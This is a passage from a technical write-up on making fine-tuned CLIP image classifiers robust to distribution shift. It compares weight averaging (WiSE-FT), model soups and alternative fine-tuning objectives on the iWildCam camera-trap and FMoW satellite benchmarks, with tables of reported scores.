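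A direct test for iWildCam would be to freeze the pretrained and fine-tuned encoders and train a new linear classifier on each, using labelled photographs from the OOD cameras. If the classifier on the fine-tuned encoder identified animals better in other photographs from those cameras, fine-tuning would have improved the features there, and the remaining gap would come mainly from the original head. If it did worse, fine-tuning would have removed useful information or made it harder for a linear classifier to use.

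## Averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights

A penalty limits how far CLIP's weights or features can move during fine-tuning. WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), the method that Wortsman and colleagues proposed in 2021, lets them move freely and then takes back part of the change. It starts with ordinary full fine-tuning from the zero-shot model. It then averages each weight with its original value:

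$$
\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1 .
$$

Here $\theta_0$ holds all the weights of zero-shot CLIP, including the classification head built from class names, and $\theta_1$ holds the fine-tuned weights. The mixing coefficient $\alpha$ runs from 0 (zero-shot) to 1 (fine-tuned). If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.20 to 0.30, then $\alpha = 0.5$ sets it to 0.25. The result is a single model the same size as the original, so classifying a photograph takes no more computation than before.

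### When averaging weights works

If fine-tuning changed only the head, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. The frozen encoder gives both models the same features $g(x)$, so

$$
g(x)^\top\big[(1-\alpha)W_0 + \alpha W_1\big] = (1-\alpha)\,g(x)^\top W_0 + \alpha\,g(x)^\top W_1 .
$$

Averaging the weights of a whole network doesn't generally average its outputs, because weights in different layers are multiplied together. In the tiny network $f(x) = v\,b\,x$, the weights $(v, b) = (1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ both give $f(x) = x$, but their average, $(0, 0)$, gives zero for every input. Averaging works much better if the two sets of weights are close together. The weights $(1, 1)$ and $(1.2, 1.3)$ multiply $x$ by 1 and 1.56, and their average multiplies it by 1.265, close to the 1.28 that averaging the outputs would give.

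In general, the two kinds of averaging agree if the outputs change linearly with the weights all the way from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$. In that case

$$
f(\theta(\alpha)) = f(\theta_0) + \alpha\,\nabla f(\theta_0)^\top(\theta_1-\theta_0) = (1-\alpha)f(\theta_0) + \alpha f(\theta_1) .
$$

Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging weights and averaging outputs gave different results in practice, so the two are only approximately equivalent for CLIP. On ImageNet, both methods improved robustness, but averaging outputs takes twice the computation because both models have to process every image.

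Averaging two networks trained from different random initial weights typically gives a model no better than chance. But earlier research had found that when two models are fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, the error often stays low along the straight path between their weights. WiSE-FT relies on a similar path between the pretrained model and its fine-tuned version.

Wortsman and colleagues tested models along this path on ImageNet and its five shifted test sets. At every $\alpha$, the averaged model was at least as accurate as the weighted average of the two endpoint accuracies. That is a natural baseline because one can always match it by using the fine-tuned model on a random share $\alpha$ of the images and the zero-shot model on the rest. For some values of $\alpha$, the averaged model was also more accurate than both endpoints.

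### How a weak model can help a stronger one

Combining two models helps most when they make different mistakes. The lower-scoring model can help even on images that both models get wrong.

| Model | Ocelot | Margay | Agouti | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 | agouti |
| Fine-tuned | 5.0 | 5.5 | 1.0 | margay |
| Average of the outputs | 4.5 | 3.75 | 2.75 | ocelot |

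Each model ranks the ocelot a close second, but their top predictions differ. Accuracy and macro F1 count only the top prediction, so they don't reflect this kind of useful information.

The evidence for such complementary errors comes from ImageNet and similar datasets. Wortsman and colleagues found that the predictions of zero-shot CLIP differed considerably from those of a linear classifier trained on ImageNet. They also measured each model's confidence as the difference between its highest and second-highest scores. The zero-shot model was more confident on shifted data, and the trained classifier was more confident on ImageNet. So when the two disagreed, the zero-shot model's answer tended to prevail on the shifted datasets, where it was more useful. The exception was ImageNet-V2, which closely copies ImageNet.

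Another experiment shows that CLIP's predictions are useful in themselves. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the outputs of zero-shot CLIP with those of EfficientNet-B6, an image model that other researchers had trained separately. Weighting the two models equally raised average accuracy on the five shifted sets from EfficientNet's 62.3% to 75.9%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 86.5% to 86.2%. EfficientNet did not start from CLIP's weights, so the gain can't come from reversing damage that fine-tuning did to them.

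On iWildCam this account is harder to believe, because zero-shot CLIP is a poor classifier there even on shifted data. WiSE-FT might instead help because fine-tuning moved the weights too far and averaging brings them part of the way back. On ImageNet, though, Wortsman and colleagues found that training less, whether through lower learning rates, fewer epochs or early stopping, gave a worse combination of ID and OOD accuracy than varying $\alpha$. They did not measure complementary errors or confidence on iWildCam or FMoW.

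### Gains with the larger encoder

Wortsman and colleagues applied WiSE-FT to the fine-tuned ViT-L/14@336px models on both datasets. The last column gives the score at the best $\alpha$, which may differ between rows.

| Test set and metric | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | $\alpha = 0.5$ | Best $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam ID, macro F1 | 15.1 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| iWildCam OOD, macro F1 | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 | 46.4 |
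| FMoW ID, average accuracy | 28.0 | 73.3 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| FMoW OOD, worst-region accuracy | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 | 49.7 |

Averaging the weights of a model that scores 15.5 at new cameras and one that scores 39.9 produced a model that scores 46.1. The ID score also rose, by 3.7 points to 55.8, and the gap between ID and OOD scores narrowed from 12.2 to 9.7 points. At that ID score, the illustrative probit line with slope 1 predicts an OOD score of 39.2, so effective robustness rises from 4.2 to 6.9 points. The line with slope 0.8 predicts 37.5, so effective robustness rises from 5.2 to 8.6 points.

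On FMoW, averaging the weights raised worst-region accuracy by 3.5 points and barely changed average ID accuracy. Accuracy in the worst region was still far below the ID average.

### A conflicting result for ViT-B/16

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* reports WiSE-FT scores for a smaller encoder on the same datasets and metrics. The best $\alpha$ was 0.8 for iWildCam and 0.9 for FMoW.

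| ViT-B/16 | iWildCam, ID | iWildCam, OOD | FMoW, ID | FMoW, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 8.7 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 47.2 | 35.6 | 68.6 | 40.2 |
| WiSE-FT, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 38.6 | 30.8 | 61.5 | 40.3 |
| WiSE-FT, best $\alpha$ | 44.8 | 33.1 | 69.2 | 42.1 |

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the iWildCam score is 4.8 points lower at new cameras and 8.6 points lower at familiar ones. The gap narrows from 11.6 to 7.8 points only because the score drops more at familiar cameras. On FMoW, the same $\alpha$ leaves worst-region accuracy unchanged and lowers accuracy on the ID set by 7.1 points. With $\alpha = 0.9$, worst-region accuracy improves by 1.9 points.

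On iWildCam, the WiSE-FT mixture with the best $\alpha$ scores below the fine-tuned model on both test sets. This is odd because $\alpha = 1$ returns the fine-tuned model unchanged, so the best $\alpha$ should never do worse than that model on the data used to choose it. The search may have left out $\alpha = 1$, or the data used to choose $\alpha$ may have predicted test performance poorly.

More likely, the rows describe different fine-tuned models. The paper's plain fine-tuning scores come from *StarFT* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), while its WiSE-FT scores on these two datasets appear to come from its own runs. If the fine-tuned model in those runs was weaker than StarFT's, the table overstates the harm from averaging. In the 2021 results, by contrast, the averaged model is made from the same fine-tuned model it is compared with.

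Some of the conflict remains even between the two WiSE-FT rows. Going from $\alpha = 0.8$ to 0.5, which weights the zero-shot and fine-tuned models equally, lowers the iWildCam scores of ViT-B/16 by 6.2 points ID and 2.3 OOD. For ViT-L/14@336px, however, equal weighting was a good choice, scoring within 0.3 points of the best $\alpha$ both ID and OOD.

The table below compares the OOD score at $\alpha = 0.5$ with the midpoint between the zero-shot and fine-tuned scores. The ImageNet rows use the average score across the five shifted sets.

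| Encoder | Dataset | Midpoint | Score at $\alpha = 0.5$ | Above midpoint | Needed to match fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14@336px | ImageNet | 71.0 | 76.9 | 5.9 | none |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 56.0 | 63.0 | 7.0 | none |
| ViT-L/14@336px | iWildCam | 27.7 | 46.1 | 18.4 | 12.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | iWildCam | 23.3 | 30.8 | 7.5 | 12.3 |
| ViT-L/14@336px | FMoW | 34.9 | 49.5 | 14.6 | 11.1 |
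| ViT-B/16 | FMoW | 29.5 | 40.3 | 10.8 | 10.7 |

All six averages beat the midpoint, so averaging the weights of ViT-B/16 evidently doesn't break the model. On ImageNet, the fine-tuned model does worse under shift than the zero-shot one, so any average above the midpoint beats the fine-tuned model. But on iWildCam, an equal average has to beat the midpoint by about 12 points to match the fine-tuned model. Only the larger encoder does this, and it does so easily.

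### Possible reasons for the conflict

Encoder size can't be the whole reason. On ImageNet, Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights equally also helped the smaller ViT-B/16, raising its average accuracy under shift from 53.8% to 63.0% and its ImageNet accuracy from 81.3% to 81.7%. Encoder size may still matter more on camera-trap photographs, but testing that would require fine-tuning both encoders on iWildCam with the same settings.

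Zero-shot CLIP is also weaker with the smaller encoder, scoring 11.0 instead of 15.5 at new cameras. Some evidence suggests that the right $\alpha$ depends on the relative strength of the two models. In Wortsman and colleagues' tests with few labels, a small $\alpha$ worked best with one image per class, when zero-shot CLIP still outperformed the trained classifier. A larger $\alpha$ worked better once the classifier did better than zero-shot CLIP. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) found that on Camelyon, a dataset of tissue slides, fine-tuned CLIP did significantly better with no zero-shot weights mixed in, whatever the amount of training data.

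By this reasoning, we would expect a large $\alpha$ to work well on iWildCam, as it does for ViT-B/16. It is harder to explain why $\alpha = 0.5$ works well with the larger encoder, since its fine-tuned model also scores about 24 points higher than its zero-shot model at new cameras. Perhaps the larger zero-shot model more often ranks the correct species second or third, as in the ocelot example, which macro F1 doesn't measure. A simple check would be to compare how often the correct label is among each model's top five predictions.

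The training settings also differed. Wortsman and colleagues used a maximum learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ by default and the largest batch that fitted on eight GPUs, which was 512 images for ViT-B/16. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* used a rate of $10^{-5}$ and a batch of 32. At that batch size, ten epochs on iWildCam take about 40,600 steps, compared with about 2,500 for a batch of 512. AdamW changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so with a third of the rate and 16 times the steps, its weights could move up to five times as far. Many steps cancel out, so the difference is probably smaller.

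Averaging could help either less or more when fine-tuning moves the weights further. It may help less because the outputs are less likely to change linearly along the path between the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights. But if fine-tuning went too far, there is also more to gain from moving part of the way back. On ImageNet, averaging was especially useful at the higher learning rate, where plain fine-tuning had lost the most robustness.

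Other changes to training can make averaging less useful. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) applied WiSE-FT to models fine-tuned on ImageNet with its own method. Averaging no longer reliably improved ID and OOD accuracy together, and a middle value of $\alpha$ was no longer close to the best. Averaging presumably has less robustness to restore when fine-tuning has preserved more of it.

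The scale of the outputs is another possible cause. If one model's scores are ten times as large as the other's, that model dominates an equal mixture. Wortsman and colleagues multiplied the zero-shot head by CLIP's learned temperature factor before fine-tuning, and for ALIGN they rescaled the zero-shot model before averaging. A different scaling in the ViT-B/16 runs could have shifted the best $\alpha$.

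Researchers have not tested any of these explanations on iWildCam. They have tested encoder size, learning rate and changes to the fine-tuning method, but only on ImageNet. An experiment on iWildCam would take fairly little compute, because fine-tuning both encoders with both sets of training settings takes four runs, and trying more values of $\alpha$ requires no further training. Until someone runs it, the 2021 result is good evidence that averaging can help on iWildCam, though the 2026 result is a good reason not to assume that $\alpha = 0.5$ will.

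### Averages of several fine-tuned models

Some of the benefit of WiSE-FT could come from averaging weights, regardless of which model the fine-tuned one is averaged with. One way to check is to average several fine-tuned models without the zero-shot weights. Model soups do this by averaging the weights of many models from a search over training settings. Researchers usually keep only the best model from such a search.

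A simple model shows how this differs from WiSE-FT. Suppose that fine-tuning run $k$ ends at

$$
\theta_k = \theta_0 + d + e_k ,
$$

where $d$ is the change that all runs have in common and $e_k$ is a random change specific to the run, with an average of zero. The average of $n$ runs keeps $d$ in full and shrinks the expected squared length of the random part to $1/n$ of its original value. WiSE-FT with $\alpha = 0.5$ shrinks the random part to a quarter, as much as a soup of four models does, but it also halves $d$. If every run learns to rely on the backgrounds at the training cameras, that habit belongs to $d$. Averaging fine-tuned models would leave it in place, and going back towards the zero-shot weights would weaken it.

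Scores on iWildCam are consistent with this. Goyal and colleagues list a model soup of more than 70 fine-tuned models alongside a single fine-tuned model, both with a large CLIP encoder. The WiSE-FT row comes from Wortsman and colleagues.

| Large CLIP encoder | ID macro F1 | OOD macro F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fine-tuned model | 55.8 | 41.4 | 14.4 |
| Model soup | 57.6 | 43.3 | 14.3 |
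| WiSE-FT, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 55.8 | 46.1 | 9.7 |

The soup improves both scores by nearly the same amount, so the gap barely changes. WiSE-FT has the same ID score as the single model but scores 4.7 points higher on new cameras. This suggests that the zero-shot weights contribute something that additional fine-tuned models would not. The comparison is not controlled, since the models come from different research groups with different training settings and possibly different versions of the encoder.

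The lo-fi method of Wortsman and colleagues also averages several fine-tuned copies of a model. Each copy is trained on a separate computer, so the computers don't have to share gradients at every training step. The main experiments used DeiT, an image model pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet with more classes. Averaging four copies of DeiT-base raised ImageNet accuracy from 85.7% for the individual copies to 86.0%. Accuracy rose more on shifted data, from 46.8% to 48.4% on ImageNet Sketch and from 56.0% to 58.4% on ImageNet-A. These gains are still small compared with the 9.2 points that WiSE-FT added for CLIP's ViT-B/16 on the ImageNet shifts.

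Adding WiSE-FT to ordinary fine-tuning of DeiT had little effect. Wortsman and colleagues suggest that WiSE-FT works by combining a generalist model with a specialist one, and that DeiT was already an ImageNet specialist before fine-tuning. Zero-shot CLIP, by contrast, is a generalist, though it does not perform very well on iWildCam.

They also tried lo-fi with CLIP's ViT-L on both WILDS datasets, starting from a linear probe, and the results resembled those for CLIP on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the averaged model roughly matched or exceeded ordinary fine-tuning on shifted data, but it needed more epochs to overtake it on in-distribution data. Averaging independently fine-tuned copies is therefore a workable substitute for constant communication between computers, but it did not clearly improve robustness as WiSE-FT did for the larger encoder on iWildCam.

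### Choosing alpha without labels from new cameras

An ecologist who sets up a new camera has no labelled photographs from it with which to choose $\alpha$. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 if nothing is known about the shift. The table shows how much accuracy this choice loses for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet.

| $\alpha$ | ImageNet accuracy | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.3 | 58.1 |
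| 0.2 | 76.4 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 80.5 | 63.5 |
| 0.5 | 81.7 | 63.0 |
| 0.7 | 82.6 | 60.6 |
| 0.9 | 82.1 | 56.6 |
| 1 | 81.3 | 53.8 |

The default's OOD score is only half a point below the best. On iWildCam, the default lowered ViT-B/16's score at new cameras by at least 2.3 points, and the drop may have been larger relative to plain fine-tuning.

Goyal and colleagues instead try ten values and keep the one with the highest score on the ID validation set. On ImageNet this tends to pick too large an $\alpha$. The table's highest ImageNet accuracy is at 0.7, where accuracy under shift is 2.9 points below its peak, though still 6.8 points above plain fine-tuning. For ViT-L/14@336px on iWildCam, this method would have worked very well, since $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the best ID score and nearly the best OOD score. It would also have ruled out equal weights for ViT-B/16, whose ID score is 6.2 points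 higher at 0.8. Checking ID scores is therefore an easy way to avoid a bad $\alpha$, even if it doesn't find the best one.

Leaving a few training cameras out of fine-tuning and choosing the $\alpha$ that works best on them would imitate the real task more closely, and it needs no labels from the new cameras. But iWildCam's validation and test cameras differ enough that using a small group of held-out cameras might make the choice unreliable, and holding them out leaves fewer cameras for fine-tuning.

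Some methods replace the single, fixed $\alpha$ with something more flexible. Matena and Raffel, whose work Wortsman and colleagues discuss, give each weight its own coefficient according to how important it is to each model, but their experiments did not cover distribution shift. Another approach is to keep a running average of the weights during training. Starting from $\mu_0 = \theta_0$, each step sets

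$$
\mu_t = \beta\,\mu_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t ,
$$

where $\theta_t$ holds the current weights and $\beta$ is slightly below 1. After $T$ steps, the zero-shot weights still make up a share $\beta^T$ of the average, so this is equivalent to WiSE-FT with $\alpha = 1 - \beta^T$, applied to an average of the fine-tuned weights. The length of training then sets $\alpha$ implicitly. With $\beta = 0.9999$, for example, the zero-shot share is 78% after 2,500 steps and 2% after 40,000.

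CaRot, a fine-tuning method that uses such a running average as a teacher for the model being trained, is an example of how this can go wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* reports that CaRot with ViT-B/16 averages 63.7% on the four shifted ImageNet sets, compared with 59.1% for plain fine-tuning. But its OOD score on iWildCam is 29.2, compared with 35.6 for plain fine-tuning, and its worst-region accuracy on FMoW is 26.8%, compared with 40.2%. Kim and colleagues think the running average makes CaRot fail wherever the zero-shot model is weak. CaRot also changes the training loss, so these scores alone can't confirm that explanation. But a teacher that starts as zero-shot CLIP gives mostly wrong answers on both datasets, and CaRot trains the model partly to match them.

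## Changing the fine-tuning objective

WiSE-FT modifies a model after plain fine-tuning, meaning full fine-tuning with the cross-entropy loss. Other methods change the training objective. Each objective preserves something different, such as the match with pretraining or the original features, so testing these methods also tests what makes fine-tuned CLIP robust. On iWildCam and FMoW, most of them raise the OOD score of ViT-B/16 by three points or less. The largest gain comes from a method that also trains CLIP on written descriptions of each class.

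### Keeping the pretraining loss

Goyal and colleagues proposed FLYP, short for "finetune like you pretrain", which keeps CLIP's contrastive loss and trains both encoders. FLYP turns each labelled photograph into an image-text pair by putting the label into a template, such as "a photo of an ocelot". The trained model then classifies images the way zero-shot CLIP does.

| Dataset (ViT-B/16) | ID, plain | ID, FLYP | OOD, plain | OOD, FLYP |
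|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and five shifted sets | 81.4 | 82.6 | 54.8 | 60.2 |
| iWildCam | 48.1 | 52.2 | 35.0 | 35.6 |
| FMoW | 68.5 | 68.6 | 39.2 | 41.3 |

FLYP adds 5.4 points under shift on ImageNet and 2.1 on FMoW. On iWildCam it mainly helps at cameras seen in training. The gain at new cameras is 0.6 points, which is smaller than FLYP's 95% confidence interval of ±1.2, and the gap between seen and new cameras grows from 13.1 to 16.6 points.

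To find the source of the gains, Goyal and colleagues changed one part of FLYP at a time. On iWildCam, replacing the contrastive loss with cross-entropy while still training both encoders lowered the ID score by 2 points and the OOD score by 0.6. Freezing the text encoder lowered them by 2.5 and 1.3 points. On ImageNet, one template worked as well as 80, so varied captions do not explain the gains. They conclude that FLYP works because it matches pretraining exactly, but the iWildCam results clearly support this only for cameras seen in training.

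A batch of 256 iWildCam photographs contains about 85 empty frames. If they all have the same caption, the contrastive loss treats 84 copies of the correct caption as wrong answers for each empty frame. Goyal and colleagues tried to fix this apparent flaw by removing such terms from the loss on PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images in two classes, but accuracy fell by 1.3 points.

The repeated captions may even help on iWildCam. Let $n_c$ be the number of photographs of class $c$ in the batch, and $s_{ic}$ the scaled similarity between image $i$ and the caption for class $c$. With a single template, the image-to-text part of the loss for an image of class $y$ is

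$$
-\log\frac{e^{s_{iy}}}{\sum_c n_c\,e^{s_{ic}}} .
$$

FLYP's loss includes the class counts $n_c$, which ordinary cross-entropy lacks. These counts account for how common each class is, so the similarities don't need to reflect it. Because the counts are absent at test time, the model is less likely to predict common classes than one fine-tuned with cross-entropy.

Suppose a blurred frame has a 90% chance of being empty and a 10% chance of showing an ocelot, and empty frames are 20 times as common as ocelots in training. A model that learned these probabilities with cross-entropy predicts "empty". Under the contrastive loss, the scores are proportional to $0.90/20 = 0.045$ for "empty" and 0.10 for the ocelot, so the model predicts an ocelot. Macro F1 weights every class equally, so favoring rare classes in this way could explain part of FLYP's ID gain on iWildCam without any benefit from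 matching the pretraining objective. Adding the log of each class's training count, $\log n_c$, to its score during cross-entropy training would test this explanation.

### Using knowledge from text

CAR-FT (context-aware robust fine-tuning) compares each image with captions that describe contexts, such as backgrounds or viewpoints, and penalises the image encoder if the resulting probabilities differ from zero-shot CLIP's. This may preserve something that zero-shot CLIP does well even on iWildCam, because a model that is poor at naming species can still recognise a night-time photograph. StarFT, which builds on FLYP, uses a language model to write prompts that mention misleading features, and keeps the fine-tuned model's predictions on these prompts close to zero-shot CLIP's.

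Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Risk Minimization*, separate the features that define a class, such as an animal's coat, from features that merely tend to accompany it, such as the vegetation. They start from the problem

$$
\min_\theta R_{\text{train}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_d R_d(\theta)\le\alpha ,
$$

where $R_d$ is the average loss in domain $d$ and $\alpha$ is the highest loss they accept in any domain. Nobody can measure the loss at every possible camera, so they replace the worst-case loss with a measure of how well the model uses the defining features:

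$$
\min_\theta\; R_{\text{label}}(\theta) + \lambda\,R_{\text{desc}}(\theta) .
$$

In DRM, $R_{\text{label}}$ is FLYP's loss, and $R_{\text{desc}}$ is a cross-entropy loss on soft labels, which spread the probability over several classes.

1. GPT-4, a language model, describes the appearance of each species without its surroundings. For the waterbuck, an antelope, it mentions a shaggy brown coat and a white ring on the rump.
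2. Zero-shot CLIP measures how well each training photograph matches the description of its labelled species.
3. DRM exponentiates these similarities and rescales them within each species, so that the best match gets 1 and the worst gets 0. If a half-hidden waterbuck gets 0.6, its soft label is 60% waterbuck, and the other classes share the remaining 40%.
4. The model trains on the true labels with ordinary captions and on the soft labels with the descriptions.
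5. At test time, DRM takes a weighted average of the predictions from the captions and the descriptions.

With ViT-B/16, DRM scores 54.1 ID and 40.0 OOD on iWildCam, compared with 48.1 and 35.0 for plain fine-tuning. On FMoW, it raises worst-region accuracy from 39.2% to 45.9% and barely changes ID accuracy. The plain fine-tuning scores come from Goyal and colleagues, but differences between runs can't easily explain gains this large.

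On iWildCam, most of DRM's OOD gain over plain fine-tuning is expected from its higher ID score. If the illustrative probit line through Koh and colleagues' ResNet-50 has a slope of 1, effective robustness is 3.0 points for plain fine-tuning and 2.4 for DRM. With a slope of 0.8, the values are 3.2 and 3.8. DRM is clearly the better model for a new camera, but its OOD score is still 14.1 points below its ID score.

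Li and colleagues then removed or changed parts of DRM on iWildCam, using ViT-L/14.

| Training (ViT-L/14, iWildCam) | ID | OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLYP with ordinary captions | 56.0 | 41.9 | 14.1 |
| FLYP with descriptions | 56.9 | 43.4 | 13.5 |
| Soft labels and descriptions only | 51.7 | 46.3 | 5.4 |
| DRM with true labels in place of soft labels | 57.3 | 45.1 | 12.2 |
| DRM without rescaling | 32.1 | 24.2 | 7.9 |
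| DRM | 61.8 | 49.2 | 12.6 |

Training only on soft labels gives a gap of 5.4 points and still beats FLYP at new cameras by 4.4 points. The frozen encoders and penalties tested on iWildCam narrowed the gap much less. The same pretrained model can have a gap of 5 or 14 points depending on the training targets, which suggests that the gap depends heavily on what the model learns from the labels.

One possible reason soft labels help is that the descriptions direct the model to the animal, as Li and colleagues intend. They tested this on Hard ImageNet, a set of photographs in 15 classes, by removing parts of the images. Removing the object lowered the images' average similarity to their descriptions by 56%, but to ordinary captions by only 2%. Removing the background lowered average similarity to the descriptions by 10% and to the captions by 31%.

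Soft labels may also reduce the harm from wrong labels. If an ecologist labels a whole burst "ocelot", the burst's empty frames will probably match the description of an ocelot poorly, so DRM gives them a low probability of showing one. Comparing the gain from soft labels on clean and mislabelled bursts would help separate the two explanations.

Descriptions evidently help, even if some of them are inaccurate. Those from the smallest version of Llama-3, another language model, included mistakes such as calling a waterbuck reddish-brown, but they still gave an OOD score of 39.2, compared with 40.0 for GPT-4's. When Li and colleagues made the soft labels from ordinary captions instead, the OOD score of ViT-L/14 fell from 49.2 to 45.1.

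DRM also helps a model that did not start from CLIP. Li and colleagues used soft labels from CLIP's ViT-L/14 to train an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, which reached an OOD score of 39.1, compared with 33.7 for standard training. The ResNet-50 had no CLIP features to preserve, so at least part of DRM's benefit comes from the information CLIP adds to the training labels.

### Holding features or outputs near the original

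A penalty on changed image vectors, the $L_2$ penalty, treats all directions alike. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* proposes SAE-FT, which uses the sparse autoencoder's dictionary to decide which changes to discourage. Let $\Delta r$ be the change in an image's vector during fine-tuning and $\Delta s$ the change in its dictionary features. The matrix $W_d$ turns the features back into a vector. SAE-FT adds

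$$
\lambda_{1}\,\lVert\Delta r - W_d\,\Delta s\rVert^2 \;+\; \frac{\lambda_{2}}{p}\sum_{k:\,s_k^0=0}|s_k|
$$

to the cross-entropy loss. The left-hand term penalises changes that the dictionary can't describe. The sum penalises any feature $k$ that is active in the fine-tuned model ($s_k$) but was inactive for the same image in zero-shot CLIP ($s_k^0$), and $p$ is the size of the dictionary. The model can freely strengthen or weaken the features that were already active.

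In one ImageNet example, zero-shot CLIP misclassifies a pirate ship as a schooner. SAE-FT corrects this by strengthening the "pirate ship" feature and weakening the "schooner" feature, both of which were already active. On ImageNet's test images, SAE-FT keeps 78% of the active features, compared with 67% for the $L_2$ penalty.

The extra control makes little difference on ImageNet, where average accuracy on the four shifted sets is 64.6% with SAE-FT and 64.5% with the $L_2$ penalty. It makes more difference on iWildCam, where the OOD score is 38.1 with SAE-FT and 34.7 with the penalty. The paper attributes the larger gap to zero-shot CLIP's weakness on iWildCam, since a weak model needs larger changes and SAE-FT allows them within the existing features.

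SAE-FT does not separate animals from backgrounds. If the features "spotted coat" and "rock" are both active in a photograph, training can strengthen either one. A model can therefore learn the backgrounds of particular cameras without activating any new features. This fits the iWildCam result, where the gap is 11.5 points with SAE-FT and 11.6 with plain fine-tuning.

The method is also sensitive to the size of the dictionary. Halving or doubling it lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A from 52.6% to about 48%, though the researchers did not retune the penalties for the new sizes.

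Penalties can also act on a model's outputs, which is called function-space regularisation. Lipsum-FT measures each image's similarity to random texts and penalises changes in these similarities. TPGM instead learns a limit on how far each layer's weights may move, and CLIPood keeps a running average of the weights. Li and colleagues report results for all three methods on ViT-B/16.

| Method (ViT-B/16) | iWildCam, ID | iWildCam, OOD | FMoW, ID | FMoW, OOD |
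|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 48.1 | 35.0 | 68.5 | 39.2 |
| TPGM | 47.5 | 35.9 | 68.4 | 39.6 |
| CLIPood | 48.4 | 36.1 | 68.2 | 40.8 |
| Lipsum-FT | 50.7 | 36.6 | 68.4 | 41.3 |

The OOD gains range from 0.4 to 2.1 points, and the 95% confidence intervals from ±0.4 to ±1.0. Limiting how much fine-tuning changes either CLIP's weights or its outputs seems to help slightly on both datasets.

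### Searching for an objective

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *AutoFT*, search for a suitable objective instead of designing one. Their loss is a weighted sum of nine terms:

$$
L = \sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i L_i .
$$

Three terms, including cross-entropy and FLYP's contrastive loss, reward correct classification. Two affect the model's confidence, two penalise large weights and two penalise distance from the pretrained weights. For each trial, AutoFT picks values for the $w_i$, the learning rate, the weight decay and the random seed, and fine-tunes CLIP for ten steps. It then scores the model on 1,000 labelled photographs from the OOD validation cameras. After 500 trials, AutoFT does a full fine-tuning run on CLIP with the best settings.

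The table shows how the result on iWildCam depends on the data used for the search.

| Data used for the search (ViT-B/16) | iWildCam, ID | iWildCam, OOD |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain fine-tuning) | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| iWildCam ID validation set | 52.3 | 35.8 |
| FMoW | 49.9 | 35.5 |
| 200 photographs from OOD validation cameras | 48.9 | 37.2 |
| 1,000 photographs from OOD validation cameras | 51.0 | 38.3 |

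When AutoFT uses only ID data, it performs almost exactly like FLYP, so its advantage at new cameras depends on labelled photographs from outside the training cameras. An objective found on FMoW helps little on iWildCam, so there is no sign that one objective is best for both datasets. On FMoW, AutoFT raises worst-region accuracy from 39.2% to 42.3% and lowers ID accuracy by 1.4 points.

Using the OOD validation set for such choices is legitimate, and Koh and colleagues selected their baselines on it. But Goyal and colleagues chose FLYP's settings on ID data, as Li and colleagues did for DRM, so AutoFT's tuning uses OOD data that theirs does not. A fairer baseline would be plain fine-tuning with the same 1,000 photographs, used either to choose the learning rate or as extra training data. If either version matched AutoFT, the elaborate objective would be unnecessary.

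A search can also lower OOD performance. When Choi and colleagues picked the settings at random in each trial, instead of learning from earlier trials, the final model scored only 24.5 at new cameras. Giving each layer its own learning rate and penalties lowered the OOD score from 38.3 to 34.6, probably because the search overfit so many settings to the small validation set.

### Leaving CLIP frozen

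Chi and colleagues' system adds a second image network to CLIP's encoder and leaves CLIP's own weights unchanged. After training, the system adapts to a new domain using a few unlabelled images from that domain, so an ecologist could use it at a new camera without labelling any of that camera's photographs.

With ViT-B/16, the system's OOD scores of 35.2 on iWildCam and 40.9% on FMoW are about the same as those of plain fine-tuning. These scores therefore don't require changing CLIP's own features, although the second network can learn new ones from the training labels. The system also receives images from the new domain before classifying them. Plain fine-tuning doesn't have this extra information, so matching its scores is a smaller achievement.

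### Comparing objectives on one encoder

The 2026 sparse autoencoder paper brings several of these methods together for ViT-B/16.

| Method (ViT-B/16) | iWildCam, ID | iWildCam, OOD | iWildCam gap | FMoW, ID | FMoW, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 47.2 | 35.6 | 11.6 | 68.6 | 40.2 |
| FLYP | 48.5 | 36.6 | 11.9 | 68.6 | 40.1 |
| CAR-FT | 45.8 | 37.0 | 8.8 | 68.4 | 40.7 |
| StarFT | 50.1 | 37.1 | 13.0 | 68.4 | 41.0 |
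| CaRot | 40.6 | 29.2 | 11.4 | 51.9 | 26.8 |
| $L_2$ penalty | 48.1 | 34.7 | 13.4 | 69.2 | 42.8 |
| SAE-FT | 49.6 | 38.1 | 11.5 | 69.2 | 42.8 |

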